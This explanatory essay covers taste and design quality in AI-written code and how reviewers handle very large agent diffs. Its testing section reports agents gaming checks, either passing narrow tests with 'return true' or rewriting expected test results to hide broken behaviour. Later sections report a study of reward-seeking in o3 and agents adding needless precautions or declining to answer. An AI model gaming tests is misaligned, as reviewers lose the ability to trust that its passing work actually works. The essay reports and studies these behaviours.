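# Taste in AI-written code and the review of very large diffs

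## Coding agents, diffs and the argument about taste

A coding agent is a language model that completes a programming task by itself, reading a code base, editing files and running commands until the task seems done. Somebody still has to decide whether the new code should go in, and many of the programmers who make that decision complain that the code works but they would not have written it that way. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made this complaint in an April 2026 talk, quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*. He said that agents' code is bloated and full of copy-paste, and that "it works, but it's just really gross".

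Programmers usually use the word "taste" for the ability to tell which of several working designs will be simplest to understand and change. They disagree about how badly AI-written code lacks it, and about whether people can supply it when a single change runs to thousands of lines. One small task can introduce most of the everyday programming terms needed to follow the dispute.

### From a request to a merge

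Suppose an online shop wants customers to see the expected delivery date on their order page. Someone types that request to a coding agent in a sentence or two. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, describes the agent's work on its *Coding Agent Benchmarks* page as understanding the task, finding its way around the repository (the store of the project's files) and editing the right files.

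A coding agent works in a loop. The model calls a tool, such as a file search, reads the result and then calls another tool. It reads a file, changes it, runs the tests and eventually reports that it has finished. In *The Coming Loop*, the open-source developer Armin Ronacher (2026) describes a second loop that programmers increasingly wrap around the first. The harness, which is the program that runs the model and gives it its tools, determines whether the task is finished. If it isn't, the harness sends the model back to work or starts a new session. An agent set up this way may work for half an hour or more before a person looks at anything.

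In the shop's case, the agent finds the code that loads an order and adds lines that put the date on the page. The diff is the list of lines it added and removed. Whoever ran the agent then submits a pull request, which consists of the diff and a description of what it is for. Other people review the pull request by reading it, asking questions and sometimes asking for changes. A maintainer, who is responsible for the code base, decides whether to merge it, which means accepting it into the main code. Once it is merged, everyone else on the project has to work with the new code.

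Experienced reviewers often put other goals ahead of finding bugs, the textbook purpose of review. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, describes review as "primarily about keeping the code base healthy". Edward Yang, who reviews pull requests for the machine learning library PyTorch and blogs as ezyang, cares most about agreement between colleagues. Yang's *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs* (December 2025) gives the example of a pull request full of needless error checks. The checks are easy to remove, since anyone can paste the reviewer's comments back into the agent. The problem is that the person who ran the agent either did not read the output or saw nothing wrong with it. In the second case, that person and the reviewer have to talk about how the system works.

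Reviewers also have less access to the reasoning behind an agent's pull request. A human author has usually weighed some alternatives and can explain the choice. Agents reason too, but the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that the tools usually discard this reasoning once the diff exists, so the reviewer has to work out why the change looks as it does.

### What tests can and cannot show

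A test is a small program that runs part of the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the one its author expects. A test of the delivery date might create an order due on 12 March, load the order page and check that "12 March" appears there. Projects run their tests on each change, and agents run them as they work. A pass is evidence that the code behaves as intended on the chosen inputs.

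Code that passes its tests may still fail on other inputs. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, Justin McCarthy (2026) recalls that early agents at the software company StrongDM learned to satisfy narrow tests with the line "return true", which returns the same answer for every input. Agents can also edit the tests, and Osmani warns reviewers about agents that break a behaviour and then rewrite the expected result to match. To address both problems, programmers can keep some tests where the agent cannot reach them and use software to generate random inputs, in far greater numbers than anyone would type by hand.

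None of these remedies addresses the design. The shop's change could be written in two ways. In the first version, three lines call the shop's existing date-formatting function. In the second, which runs to sixty lines, the agent writes a new formatting function, adds a check for orders without a delivery date (the shop never saves an order without one) and adds a fallback that guesses the missing date. Both versions print "12 March" and both pass. The difference matters months later, when the shop decides to print the weekday as well. With the first version, a programmer edits one function. With the second, the programmer has to discover that there are two, and will probably spend a while finding out whether orders without dates exist.

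Programmers need test results to be unaffected by the structure of the code. Refactoring means changing that structure without changing what the code does, and programmers run the tests to confirm that its behavior is the same. If the results also depended on how tidy the structure was, they would change whenever someone tidied the code, and nobody could use them for this check.

### The argument in five premises

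Several programmers have written down parts of an argument about what all this means for review. Put together, it runs:

1. Current models' code works more often than it is well designed.
2. Tests do not reveal the difference.
3. Agents produce more code than people can read line by line.
4. A skilled reader can judge a design quickly.
5. No automatic judge does this as well.

The review of large AI-written diffs depends on experts judging a design quickly from its visible shape, without reading every line.

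Four of the premises each rule out an easier answer. If models designed as well as they code, a reviewer would have little to catch. If tests exposed weak design, running them would be enough, and if diffs stayed short, people could read them. If a machine judged design as well as an expert, it could do the review instead. Without premise 4, the other four would lead to a bleaker conclusion, that nobody properly reviews the design of large diffs.

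The argument also assumes that somebody will have to change the code later, which often isn't true. Osmani notes that duplication does far less harm when the code may be gone in a month, and Ronacher gladly leaves agents running unattended on performance experiments, security scans and research, where the code they produce along the way doesn't need to last. The five premises matter for code that people expect to keep.

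### Who holds it, and who does not

Ronacher accepts almost all of the argument. In *The Coming Loop* (June 2026), he calls current models' code "too defensive, too complex, too local in its reasoning", which is a strong form of premise 1. He writes that the models add fallbacks for bad states that a good designer would make impossible, and that loops make this worse because each pass can add another small defence. He sees very little progress and suspects that hands-off use has made the results worse than they were the previous autumn.

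Four months earlier, Ronacher (2026) had argued for premise 3 in *The Final Bottleneck*. Writing code used to be slower than reviewing it, and now work piles up at review. He added that review "cannot really be automated", because any machine that can review code well will do so while the code is being written, so whatever reaches a person has already passed the best machine review available. A person still has to answer for the result, because a machine can't. This resembles premise 5, but someone could accept his argument and still think that models judge design perfectly well.

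Ronacher also does more than glance at a diff's shape, because he wants to be able to explain under pressure what his system does without asking a model first.

The nearest thing to premise 4 in everyday practice is the reviewer's list of warning signs. Congdon's *What I Look For in AI Assisted PRs* (2025) lists tests for edge cases (unusual inputs or states) that will hardly ever occur, "a weird level of paranoia about exceptions being thrown", and code that silently swallows errors. A practised reader can notice these before following the program's logic, but the argument depends on the larger claim that such a reader can recognise that an entire design is wrong.

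ezyang supplies the view of skill behind this premise, caring more about a colleague's ability to read code, reason about the big picture and "have good taste" than about the ability to type code out. But ezyang (2026), in *Read Less, Steer More*, has different advice for juniors who ask how to get better at reading all this output. They should steer the agent so closely, at least while learning, that the code holds no surprises, much as nobody complains about having to read what they have just written. On that advice the very large unread diff never comes into being.

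The volume of code is the least disputed part of the argument. Osmani, who is far more optimistic about agents than Ronacher, says the time when a human read every line is over. He cites the maintainers of the OCaml programming language, who rejected an AI-generated pull request of 13,000 lines. The code was not necessarily bad, but nobody had time to review it.

In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, which dates its observations to June 2026, the engineer Dan Luu accepts premise 3 but rejects the conclusion. Luu writes that one person with agents can easily produce more code than ten people could review, and is comfortable shipping that code without human review. This confidence comes from a decade at Centaur, a small processor designer that did not review code by default. Around a thousand machines there generated and ran tests around the clock,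 and the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Luu does not trust agents to set up this kind of testing on their own, and finds the tests they write by default poor. Luu therefore spends the effort that others put into review on directing the testing.

Luu and Ronacher are partly measuring different things. Luu looks at bugs that reach users, which tests can find. Ronacher looks at whether a person can still understand the system and change it safely. A program could do very well on the first measure while getting steadily worse on the second. McCarthy goes further than Luu and would drop the second measure. One of StrongDM's rules, published in February 2026, is "Code must not be reviewed by humans", and another forbids humans to write it. If only agents will ever work on the code, whether a person finds it simple may not matter much, unless agents also work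 better on simple code.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) takes a position somewhere between these. In August he wrote that people who use agents must be able to verify confidently that a change is right. He added that this sometimes means reading every line, but that reading every line was never the most effective way to check a change.

Premise 1 might also be true only for now. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced in April, Soohoon Choi expects competition to solve the problem, because good code is cheaper to generate and maintain and the models that write it will therefore win customers. Dubach likewise sees no fundamental obstacle to training models for taste, and says only that AI companies have not done it yet.

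### The strongest models at the end of 2026

A claim about "current models" depends on which models the person was using. As of early December 2026, the two strongest on general measures are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November. They lead the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch's Hong (2026) tried them and four other models on the group's own work tasks, and none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Google followed with Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

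The order is less settled for programming. On 10 November, the day Fable 5.2 came out, IT之家's Chinese news report *全球最强AI模型* (2026) put it ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on 206 tasks from eleven fields. They ranked it first overall but called it bad at software engineering, and they considered Fable 5.2 smart but expensive.

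Results from earlier in the year are for earlier models. When Ronacher wrote his complaint in June, he named Fable 5, then new, as an example. By 9 September its successor, Fable 5.1, was level with GPT-6 Astra on the Coding Agent Index, a combined score from Artificial Analysis (2026). That tie is hard to compare with scores from later in the autumn because the index has changed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, since October one of its three parts has graded agents' changes to real open-source projects on whether a maintainer would merge them.

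## What good taste in software design means

Taste here means the ability to tell which working designs will be simpler to understand and change. A design is the set of choices that divide a program into parts: what each part does, what it has to know about the others, and how the program stores its data. If taste is an ability, a person can be wrong about a design. Many code review comments aren't about design in this sense, and people settle them in other ways.

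### What taste is not

Questions of correctness have answers that a test can check. Suppose the online shop promises free delivery on orders of €50 or more:

```python
free_delivery = order.total > 50
free_delivery = order.total >= 50
```

The upper line charges a customer who spends exactly €50. One test with such an order exposes the mistake.

Formatting is the layout of the code on the page. These lines do the same thing in the same way:

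```python
total=price*quantity
total = price * quantity
```

Many projects leave code layout to a program that formats every file the same way. Google covers such matters in style guides, and Schwartz's *Style Guides and Rules* describes their rules as mandatory laws rather than recommendations.

Local convention covers choices where almost any answer would do as long as everyone gives the same one:

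```python
deliveryDate = order.ship_date + transit_time
delivery_date = order.ship_date + transit_time
```

If names in the rest of a codebase have underscores, a new name should too. A newcomer with excellent taste would still have to look at the existing code to know that.

Personal preference is harder to separate from design, because people have reasons for their preferences. Both of these collect the late orders:

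```python
late = list(filter(is_late, orders))

late = []
for order in orders:
    if is_late(order):
        late.append(order)
```

In *What is "good taste" in software engineering?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke prefers `filter` to loops and argues that it rules out a class of counting mistakes. But a loop makes performance easier to reason about and is easier to extend, such as to take two items at a time. Goedecke concludes that engineers who prefer loops care about different things and are no less skilled.

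Google's code review standard, quoted in *Entries for September 2025*, similarly separates design from style and personal preference. Reviewers should follow the style guide on matters of style and treat any style point it doesn't cover as personal preference. Design is "almost never a pure style issue", and reviewers should judge it on underlying principles. If the author can show that several designs are equally valid, the reviewer should accept the author's choice, even if they would have chosen differently.

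### Torvalds's linked list

Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux kernel, gave a well-known example of taste in a 2016 TED interview. It concerns a linked list, a chain of records in memory. Each record holds some data and a pointer, the memory address of the next record. A separate variable, `head`, points to the first record. To remove a record, the program finds the pointer to it and changes that pointer to the address of the following record.

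*An illustration of good taste in code* reproduces both of the versions that Torvalds compared. The textbook version, shortened here and with plainer names, goes like this:

```c
previous = NULL;
current = head;
while (current != entry) {
    previous = current;
    current = current->next;
}
if (previous == NULL)
    head = entry->next;
else
    previous->next = entry->next;
```

At the start, `current` points to the first record and `previous` points to nothing, which C writes as `NULL`. The loop moves along the chain until `current` reaches the record to remove, with `previous` one step behind. The last line then makes the previous record point to the record after `current`. But the first record has no previous record, so to remove it the program has to change `head`, and the programmer adds an `if` for this special case.

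Torvalds prefers a version with a pointer to a pointer:

```c
link = &head;
while (*link != entry)
    link = &(*link)->next;
*link = entry->next;
```

In C, `&` gives the location of something and `*` gives the contents of a location. The first line sets `link` to the location of `head`. The second line checks whether the pointer at that location points to the unwanted record. If it doesn't, the third line sets `link` to the location of the `next` pointer in the record it does point to. When the loop stops, `link` holds the location of the pointer to the unwanted record, and the last line overwrites that pointer.

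In a list of three records, A, B and C, removing B takes one pass through the loop, which leaves `link` at A's `next` pointer. The last line then redirects that pointer to C. To remove A, the loop doesn't run at all, so `link` is still at `head`, and the same last line redirects `head` to B. The textbook version needs a special case because the programmer chose to keep track of the previous record, which the first record lacks. This version doesn't need one because every record in the list has a pointer leading to it.

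*An illustration of good taste in code* turns the textbook version into the other version in small steps. The first step is to notice that both branches of the `if` store the same value, `entry->next`, and differ only in where they put it. Both versions pass a small test that removes a middle record and then the first one.

Other programmers have argued about the example for years. Torvalds had already used it in 2012, in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Answers Your Questions*, as proof that people who write the `if` don't understand pointers. In Word Aligned's *Two star programming* (2013), a programmer who had been fairly confident about pointers admits that he would have written the `if` too and calls Torvalds's way "much better". In the forum thread *Applying the Linus Torvalds "Good Taste" Coding Requirement*, one programmer points out that neither version checks whether the record is in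 the list. A commenter in *Linus' idea of "good taste" code* (2016) calls the pointer version elegant but thinks it is fine only because everything happens inside one function.

I think these objections make the definition more precise, because "simpler" depends on the reader. Kernel programmers routinely use pointers to pointers, while a team that seldom uses C might reasonably keep the `if`. Goedecke similarly defines good taste as choosing the engineering values that suit the project, and bad taste as mostly inflexibility. Whether the missing check is a flaw also depends on context. It is one if other code might try to remove a record that isn't there, which a reader can't tell from these few lines.

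### Ousterhout's deep modules

John Ousterhout, a computer scientist at Stanford, gives a more general account in his book *A Philosophy of Software Design*. In SE Radio's *John Ousterhout on A Philosophy of Software Design* (2022), he says the most important principle is to keep complexity down, because people can only build what they can understand. His slides for a 2018 talk, *Can Great Programmers Be Taught?*, trace complexity to dependencies and obscurity. Code has a dependency when a programmer who changes one piece has to think about another, and it is obscure when something the programmer needs to know is hidden.

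Ousterhout's main tool against both is the deep module. A module is a part of a program that groups related functions. His lecture notes *Modular Design* (2018) define a module's interface as anything about it that other modules must know. He pictures a module as a rectangle, where the area represents how much the module does and the length of the top edge represents the complexity of its interface. A deep module is tall and narrow, which means it does a lot and people need to know little about it to use it.

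The slides give the Unix operating system's file functions as an example. A program needs only five calls to open, close, read, write and move around in a file. Behind them, the system arranges data on the disk, checks permissions and keeps recently used data in memory. The slides' example of a shallow method is a single line of Java in a wrapper:

```java
private void addNullValueForAttribute(String attribute) {
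    data.put(attribute, null);
}
```

A programmer who comes across this method has to learn a new name but gains almost nothing, since the one line inside it is as easy to write as the call.

Ousterhout's other well-known principle is to define errors out of existence. He designed the programming language Tcl, whose `unset` command deletes a variable. He assumed that nobody would delete a variable that didn't exist, so he made that an error. But programmers did it constantly while cleaning up after an interrupted task, and they wrapped almost every `unset` in extra code to discard the error. He now thinks the command should have meant "make sure this variable does not exist". If the variable was already absent, the command would then do nothing and raise no error.

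Deleting an open file is another of his examples. Windows used to block the deletion, and users had to find the program that had the file open. Unix removes the file's name at once and keeps the contents until the last program closes the file. Torvalds's list code does much the same on a smaller scale, because a better choice of what to track turns a special case into an ordinary one.

This principle is easy to misuse. Ousterhout's students build a network server, where connections do fail, and some hand in projects without any error checks. They tell him that they defined the errors out of existence, and he replies that they just ignored them. Good taste in error handling therefore requires knowing which failures can happen. A programmer without that knowledge may omit necessary checks or add unnecessary ones, and people usually complain that coding agents add too many.

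### A forecast or the preference of a group

Ousterhout's working hypothesis is that his principles are absolute, and he says he has yet to see a different set that works as well. But on his page for *A Philosophy Of Software Design*, he reports significant differences with Robert Martin, who wrote *Clean Code*, over how long methods should be and what comments are for. In *APOSD vs. Clean Code* (2025), Ousterhout invited readers to comment on his long written debate with Martin. One reader replied that five developers applying Martin's rule that a function should do one thing would divide the same code differently.

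Experts who disagree like this could still be disagreeing about something real. Calling one design better than another can be a prediction that later changes will take less time, require fewer edited lines or introduce fewer bugs, and such predictions can fail. During the debate, Martin returned to a program for finding prime numbers that he had refactored 18 years earlier. He had thought at the time that its names made his intent clear, but he now needed an hour-long bike ride to understand one step.

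The forecast is only partly testable because it depends on which changes people eventually ask for and who makes them. If the shop never wants to print the weekday, its duplicate date-formatting function may never cause a problem. Teams also almost never build the same product twice to compare designs. Ousterhout would accept schedules 5 or 10% slower for better design and expects to gain far more than that, but he concedes on SE Radio that nobody has quantified the gain.

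The review *Increasing, not Diminishing* (2024) describes a study in which Sjøberg and colleagues hired six developers to maintain four Java systems that did the same job. They examined the effect of 12 "code smells", which are recognisable signs of weak structure, but advised programmers to limit the size of their code instead. The review also cites the opposite finding, that smells do more harm than file size when people edit and navigate code.

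Coding agents make the experiment much easier to run, because researchers can give one agent the same task on two versions of a code base. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed function bodies from real projects and had agents write replacements. They kept only replacements that passed the tests for the original behaviour. An agent then attempted a follow-on task, once on the agent-written code and once on the human original. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, it succeeded less often on the agent-written code, by up to 13.1 percentage points.

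Standard measures of complexity mostly failed to explain this gap, although it looks like an effect of weak design. The clearest predictors were small differences in how the code validated input and handled errors, so some of the gap may come from bugs that the tests missed, which would be a problem of correctness rather than design. The models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are also well behind current ones.

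A later experiment found no such effect once the tests passed. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. Agents made each later change twice, once starting from the developers' earlier work and once from their own. Their success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. But when that code passed all the earlier tests and had not already solved the next task, their success rate was 2.7 points higher than with the developers' code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1).

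This is good evidence that small changes that really work don't hinder the next agent. It is weaker evidence about long-term design. The developers' versions of the changes typically touched one file and 17 lines, half the projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, and each sequence ended after three changes. Both experiments also measured only the effect on agents. Patel and colleagues left out human programmers because they would have had to recruit many of them.

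The rival view is that taste is the preference of a group. In *Why We Like Things*, Nguyen summarises the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's view that people's tastes come from their social class and help them rise socially, though Nguyen finds this too cynical. The essay *What Do Engineers Mean When We Say "Taste"?* compares senior engineers to the test pilots in Tom Wolfe's *The Right Stuff*, who recognised a quality in each other but never spelled it out, which helped keep other people out. Programmers also now have a motive to believe in taste. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby told Nguyen that talk of taste as the last thing left to humans reflects industry leaders' anxiety about what remains of their jobs.

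Some research on maintainability cannot show which of the two readings is right. *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill, 2024) compared several automatic measures with human assessments of code. The measure sold by CodeScene, where two of the three researchers work, did better than the average human expert. Because the standard was other people's assessments, this result shows that software can predict what a group of experts will think of some code, but their opinion might still be a poor guide to how much work the code will need later.

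Programmers can distinguish the two readings by counting drawbacks that don't depend on sharing the group's preferences. The extra code around `unset` is one, and even a programmer who dislikes everything else in Ousterhout's book can count it. Nobody has produced a similar count for `filter` against loops, so for now that choice looks like preference. Programmers use the word "taste" for both, but only taste in the forecasting sense gives a reviewer grounds for rejecting working code.

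### A hard case: almost good code

Entropic Thoughts' *LLMs and almost good code* describes a function that is a somewhat hard case for the definition. The blog's author asked a leading model for a routine change of just over 200 lines. The change included a 24-line function to turn user text into a safe value for an HTTP header, part of the information sent with a web request or response. The author could see that the function was rather complicated, but the idea behind it was right and the tests covered the edge cases that mattered, so he accepted it.

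Then an automatic check failed because it requires the tests to run every statement, and one part of the function never ran. The function replaces unusual characters with two-digit hexadecimal codes, and this part adds a leading zero to codes that have only one digit. Only characters numbered below 16 have one-digit codes, and an earlier step had already removed every character numbered below 32, so no test could reach the padding.

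The author replaced the hand-written encoding with a call to an existing URL-encoding function. This cut 15 lines, about 8% of the whole change, and removed the need to handle padding. Just deleting the padding would have been a poor fix, because the encoding step would then have worked only as long as the earlier step stayed in place.

The author notes that the shorter version encodes some characters unnecessarily, and that the model's code is better in that sense. Both versions still count as working designs, because they produce a legal and safe header value, which is all the task required. The shorter one is easier to understand, so by the definition it shows better taste.

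Accepting the longer one was still reasonable. The author calls it "highly local", meaning that anyone could replace it later without touching other code. A reviewer with taste can identify the simpler design, but still has to decide whether the difference is worth an afternoon's work. The author worries about this happening repeatedly, since the task was easy and he would have shipped the excess if an unrelated check had not stopped him. Ousterhout similarly says that complexity in general builds up from dozens of small compromises a week by each programmer on a project.

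### Local and structural faults

A fault is local if a programmer can fix it without changing code anywhere else, and structural if other code has come to rely on it. The distinction matters because, as Ousterhout writes in his lecture notes, a system whose modules were completely independent would be only as complex as its worst module. A bad interface affects more people than a messy function behind a clean interface, because everyone who uses the interface has to deal with it, not just those who open the code.

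The size of a fault is a poor guide to which kind it is. Suppose the agent has to store the shop's delivery date and could do it in either of these ways:

```python
order.delivery_date = "12 March"
order.delivery_date = date(2026, 3, 12)
```

Both put the right words on the order page, given the shop's formatting function. But if the shop stores the date as text, it needs code that turns the text back into a date and guesses the year before it can sort orders by date, print the weekday or translate the page. After twelve months, thousands of saved orders contain text, and the emails and sales reports depend on it. Fixing that one line then means converting the saved orders and changing every program that reads them. One person could still replace the 24-line header function in a few minutes.

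In *The software industry* (2026), apenwarr, the chief executive of the networking company Tailscale, describes adding spending limits to Aperture, a new product that manages the use of language models, in a change of about 12,000 lines. His original rules for the limits turned out badly, so he reworked the data structures, which changed how the program imported prices and, in turn, how it stored the limits. He could do this because the product was new. He expects that changes on this scale would break things in Tailscale's main product, which has millions of users and more than seven years of work behind it.

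A local fault can also become structural without anyone editing the faulty code. The longer and shorter functions encode some characters differently, so if another program began comparing those encoded header values character by character, anyone replacing one function with the other would have to find and change that program too.

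## Too many checks and missed edge cases

Ronacher, Congdon and ezyang all complain about needless error checks in agents' code. Programmers call checks and fallbacks against errors "defensive code", whether or not those errors can occur. Every serious program needs some, so the complaint must be that agents put it in the wrong places. Some defensive code also hides errors that do occur.

### A lookup that returns 0

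Suppose the online shop keeps its delivery fees in a database table with one row per country. An agent writes a function to look up a fee:

```python
def delivery_fee(db, country):
    try:
        row = db.fetch_one(
            "SELECT fee FROM delivery_fees WHERE country = ?", country)
        return row["fee"]
    except Exception:
        log.warning("Could not load delivery fee, using 0")
        return 0
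```

When something goes wrong, Python raises an exception. The exception stops the current function and passes the error up to the code that called it, then to that code's caller, until some `except` block catches it. The block here catches every kind of error, writes a line to a log file and returns 0. A plainer version leaves the block out:

```python
def delivery_fee(db, country):
    row = db.fetch_one(
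        "SELECT fee FROM delivery_fees WHERE country = ?", country)
    return row["fee"]
```

The caller gets the same result from both until something breaks:

| Situation | Version that catches everything | Plainer version |
|---|---|---|
| The fee is €4.90 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| Delivery is free | 0 | 0 |
| The connection drops | 0 | exception |
| The table is really called `shipping_fees` | 0 | exception |

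With the first version, callers can't tell free delivery from a broken database. If the database fails, the checkout page charges nothing for delivery and the shop pays for it. A monthly report on average fees comes out too low, with no sign of an error. With the plainer version, the checkout page can catch the exception and ask the customer to try again, and the report can stop with an error that names the missing table.

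The first version is also more likely to pass an integration test, which runs several parts of a program together. Suppose the test places an order and checks that a confirmation appears. If the agent got the table's name wrong, the plainer version crashes and fails the test, while the first version confirms the order without a delivery fee and passes. The test would catch the mistake only if it also checked that the total was correct for a country where delivery costs money.

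Errors in checks can stay hidden for a long time. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a production system that automatically audited its own rules. The audit's summary counted only failed checks. Checks that crashed had a different status, so the summary left them out and printed "all invariants hold". Later, on the same system, 67 checks ran empty code for months and passed every time.

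The caller may also be another agent, and agents handle failures badly when they look like ordinary results. *SilentProbe* (2026) studied what happens when a web service returns an empty list instead of an error for an unfamiliar search term. The models tried another term in 11 of the 94 runs that ended with an empty list, and never recovered a real result. Most of their answers hedged somewhat, but in 41% of cases the user still got a false negative.

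### The reinforcement-learning explanation

Several programmers blame the excess checks on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a grader scores a model's attempts at tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the best-known version of this argument, Karpathy (2025) wrote that models are "mortally terrified of exceptions, in any infinitesimally likely case" and asked for better rewards when exceptions occur.

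The explanation goes like this. On coding tasks, the grader runs tests. A crash fails the tests and costs the attempt most or all of its score, but a redundant check doesn't change the results, so it costs almost nothing. Say a state has probability *p* of coming up in the tests, a crash would cost *C* points and the check costs *c* points. Adding the check then raises the expected score whenever

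*p* × *C* > *c*

If *c* is zero, the check is worth adding for any *p* above zero. For a programmer who maintains the code, *c* is well above zero because people will have to keep reading the check. A silent default like the 0 does even better under such a grader because it can make a wrong program pass.

Some proponents add that earlier models, which had less of this training, wrote cleaner code that broke more often. Figures for older models in *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026), which tested scripts for construction safety, loosely fit this claim. GPT-4o-Mini included error handling in only 3.3% of its scripts, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 21.3% and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 23.3%. But all three are lightweight models from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't show how often the stronger models that people complain about would have included error handling on the same tasks.

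All of this is inference from how the code looks. Karpathy begins his post by admitting that he doesn't know what the labs are doing during this training.

The closest thing to an experiment is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI. The researchers took four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in its reinforcement learning and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents claimed that the grader rewards code that catches errors and that users prefer code that fails immediately. For another, the documents swapped the two preferences. The researchers did the same for two other style choices, including the choice between single and double quotation marks, and then looked at the code each copy wrote.

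On average across the three choices and 14 sets of tasks, later o3 snapshots followed the grader's supposed preference more. When the documents instead described a conflict between the preferences of users and OpenAI's leadership, the choices changed much less during training. Reinforcement learning therefore made o3's coding style depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded. This supports part of the explanation, but the study doesn't show that real graders favour defensive code, and o3 is now an old model.

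### How often agents guard against the impossible

*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the habit of adding unneeded precautions. It uses 200 pairs of tasks built from 50 open-source projects. The two tasks in each pair differ in one fact, which determines whether a precaution makes sense.

In one pair, the agent has to replace an old way of counting bits with a newer Python method. One variant of the project supports only Python 3.10 and later, where the method always exists, so a fallback for older versions could never run. In the other variant, according to a note in the code, a separate tool still built for Python 3.8 uses copies of these files, so a fallback is reasonable.

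Fifty of the pairs concern failures that one variant of the project rules out in this way. Across eight models, agents took precautions in 30.2% of runs where the failure was impossible and in 39.2% of runs where it was not ruled out. Ruling out the failure therefore lowered the rate by only nine percentage points.

The models varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took needless precautions in 12.7% of these runs, while the newer and more capable Claude Opus 5 did so in 48.7%. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.5 did worse than its three successors. So the habit doesn't simply grow with capability, and it probably isn't an unavoidable result of training models to pass tests.

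These percentages don't measure how often the problem comes up in ordinary work, because Luo and colleagues modelled the tasks on situations from real sessions in which agents had already overdone their precautions. The precautions include needless backups and file locks as well as checks in the code.

### Where a check belongs

Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models Luo and colleagues tested, both publish instructions against the habit. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to overengineer, and suggests a prompt with the rule "Only validate at system boundaries (user input, external APIs)". Inside those boundaries, the agent should trust the guarantees of the program's own code and its frameworks. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* recommends a prompt that forbids broad catches, silent defaults and "success-shaped fallbacks", a term that fits the fee of 0.

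A system boundary is a place where data arrives from something the programmers don't control, such as a customer's form, an uploaded file or another company's service. That data could be almost anything, so when the customer submits the form, the shop should check that it delivers to the chosen country. After that, `delivery_fee` doesn't need to check whether the country is blank or misspelled. Sometimes the database makes a check unnecessary. For example, if it rejects orders without a delivery date, code that reads orders never has to handle a missing one.

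The database connection is also a boundary, because it can drop. `delivery_fee` is the wrong place to handle that, since it has no sensible fee to return. If it lets the error surface, the checkout page can ask the customer to wait. Letting an error surface allows it to be handled by code that has enough information to respond properly. In other cases, a redesign removes the special case altogether, as in Torvalds's linked list.

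### The cases that models miss

Models also leave out checks that matter. In Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an engineer at the security company asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate this C function into Python:

```c
int increment(int n) {
    return n + 1;
}
```

All three wrote the obvious translation:

```python
def increment(n: int) -> int:
    return n + 1
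```

In C, an `int` has a largest value, usually 2,147,483,647, and the language doesn't define what happens when a program adds one to it. The number might wrap round to a negative one, or the program might crash. Python's integers have no fixed maximum. None of the models' output included this difference.

Whether this matters depends on facts outside the function. If the number counts the shop's orders, it will never get near the limit. But the original programmer may have known that their compiler wraps the number around, and may have relied on that elsewhere. A careful translator would at least have raised the question. This is a single tiny example, and the models are about a year old, so it doesn't show how often models miss such cases.

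Larger collections of failures include many missing checks. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analysed 86,726 compilation and runtime errors from seven models and repeatedly found missing boundary checks and weak handling of input. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 170 silent security failures in agentic systems, and the most frequent type was an omission. Both studies started from code that had failed, so neither figure shows how often such failures occur.

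A model can also add a necessary check but get its condition wrong. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) gives the example of a blog program in which a video post can contain either an embed code or a video file, but not both. The program should reject a file whenever the embed field has been set, even to an empty string. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B wrote a check that ignores empty strings, so it lets some forbidden combinations through. The example test set the embed code to "something", which satisfies both the correct condition and the model's, so it didn't help the model choose between them.

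Models add needless checks and also miss necessary ones. A programmer who was merely too cautious would rarely miss a necessary check, so the underlying problem seems to be that models have trouble telling possible states from impossible ones. The reinforcement-learning explanation accounts for the needless checks better than the missed ones, since it doesn't explain why a model fails to think of a case at all.

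Another story from Trail of Bits has both mistakes in one pull request. The company's tool Vendetect, which looks for copied code, crashed on a developer's repository, and the developer asked Claude for a fix. Claude blamed a recursive function, one that calls itself. Deep recursion can crash a Python program, but this function's inputs never allowed more than a few levels. Claude rewrote it without recursion, which stopped the crash but left the tool producing no output. Claude had missed the edge case that caused the crash. The repository contained two files whose names differed only in capital letters, and macOS treats such names as the same by default.

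More caution wouldn't fix this. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested three GPT-5.6 models on counting tasks in which the web service sometimes failed silently. Without any guard, the models reported a wrong count in 59.0% to 89.4% of the faulty runs. When the prompt told them to check the data, wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but accuracy on sound data also fell, from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models mostly refused to answer. The paper's guard, which works from the harness, left at most 1.4% of answers wrong and kept accuracy on sound data at 98.1%. These were not programming tasks, but a general instruction to add fewer checks could easily leave code with too few.

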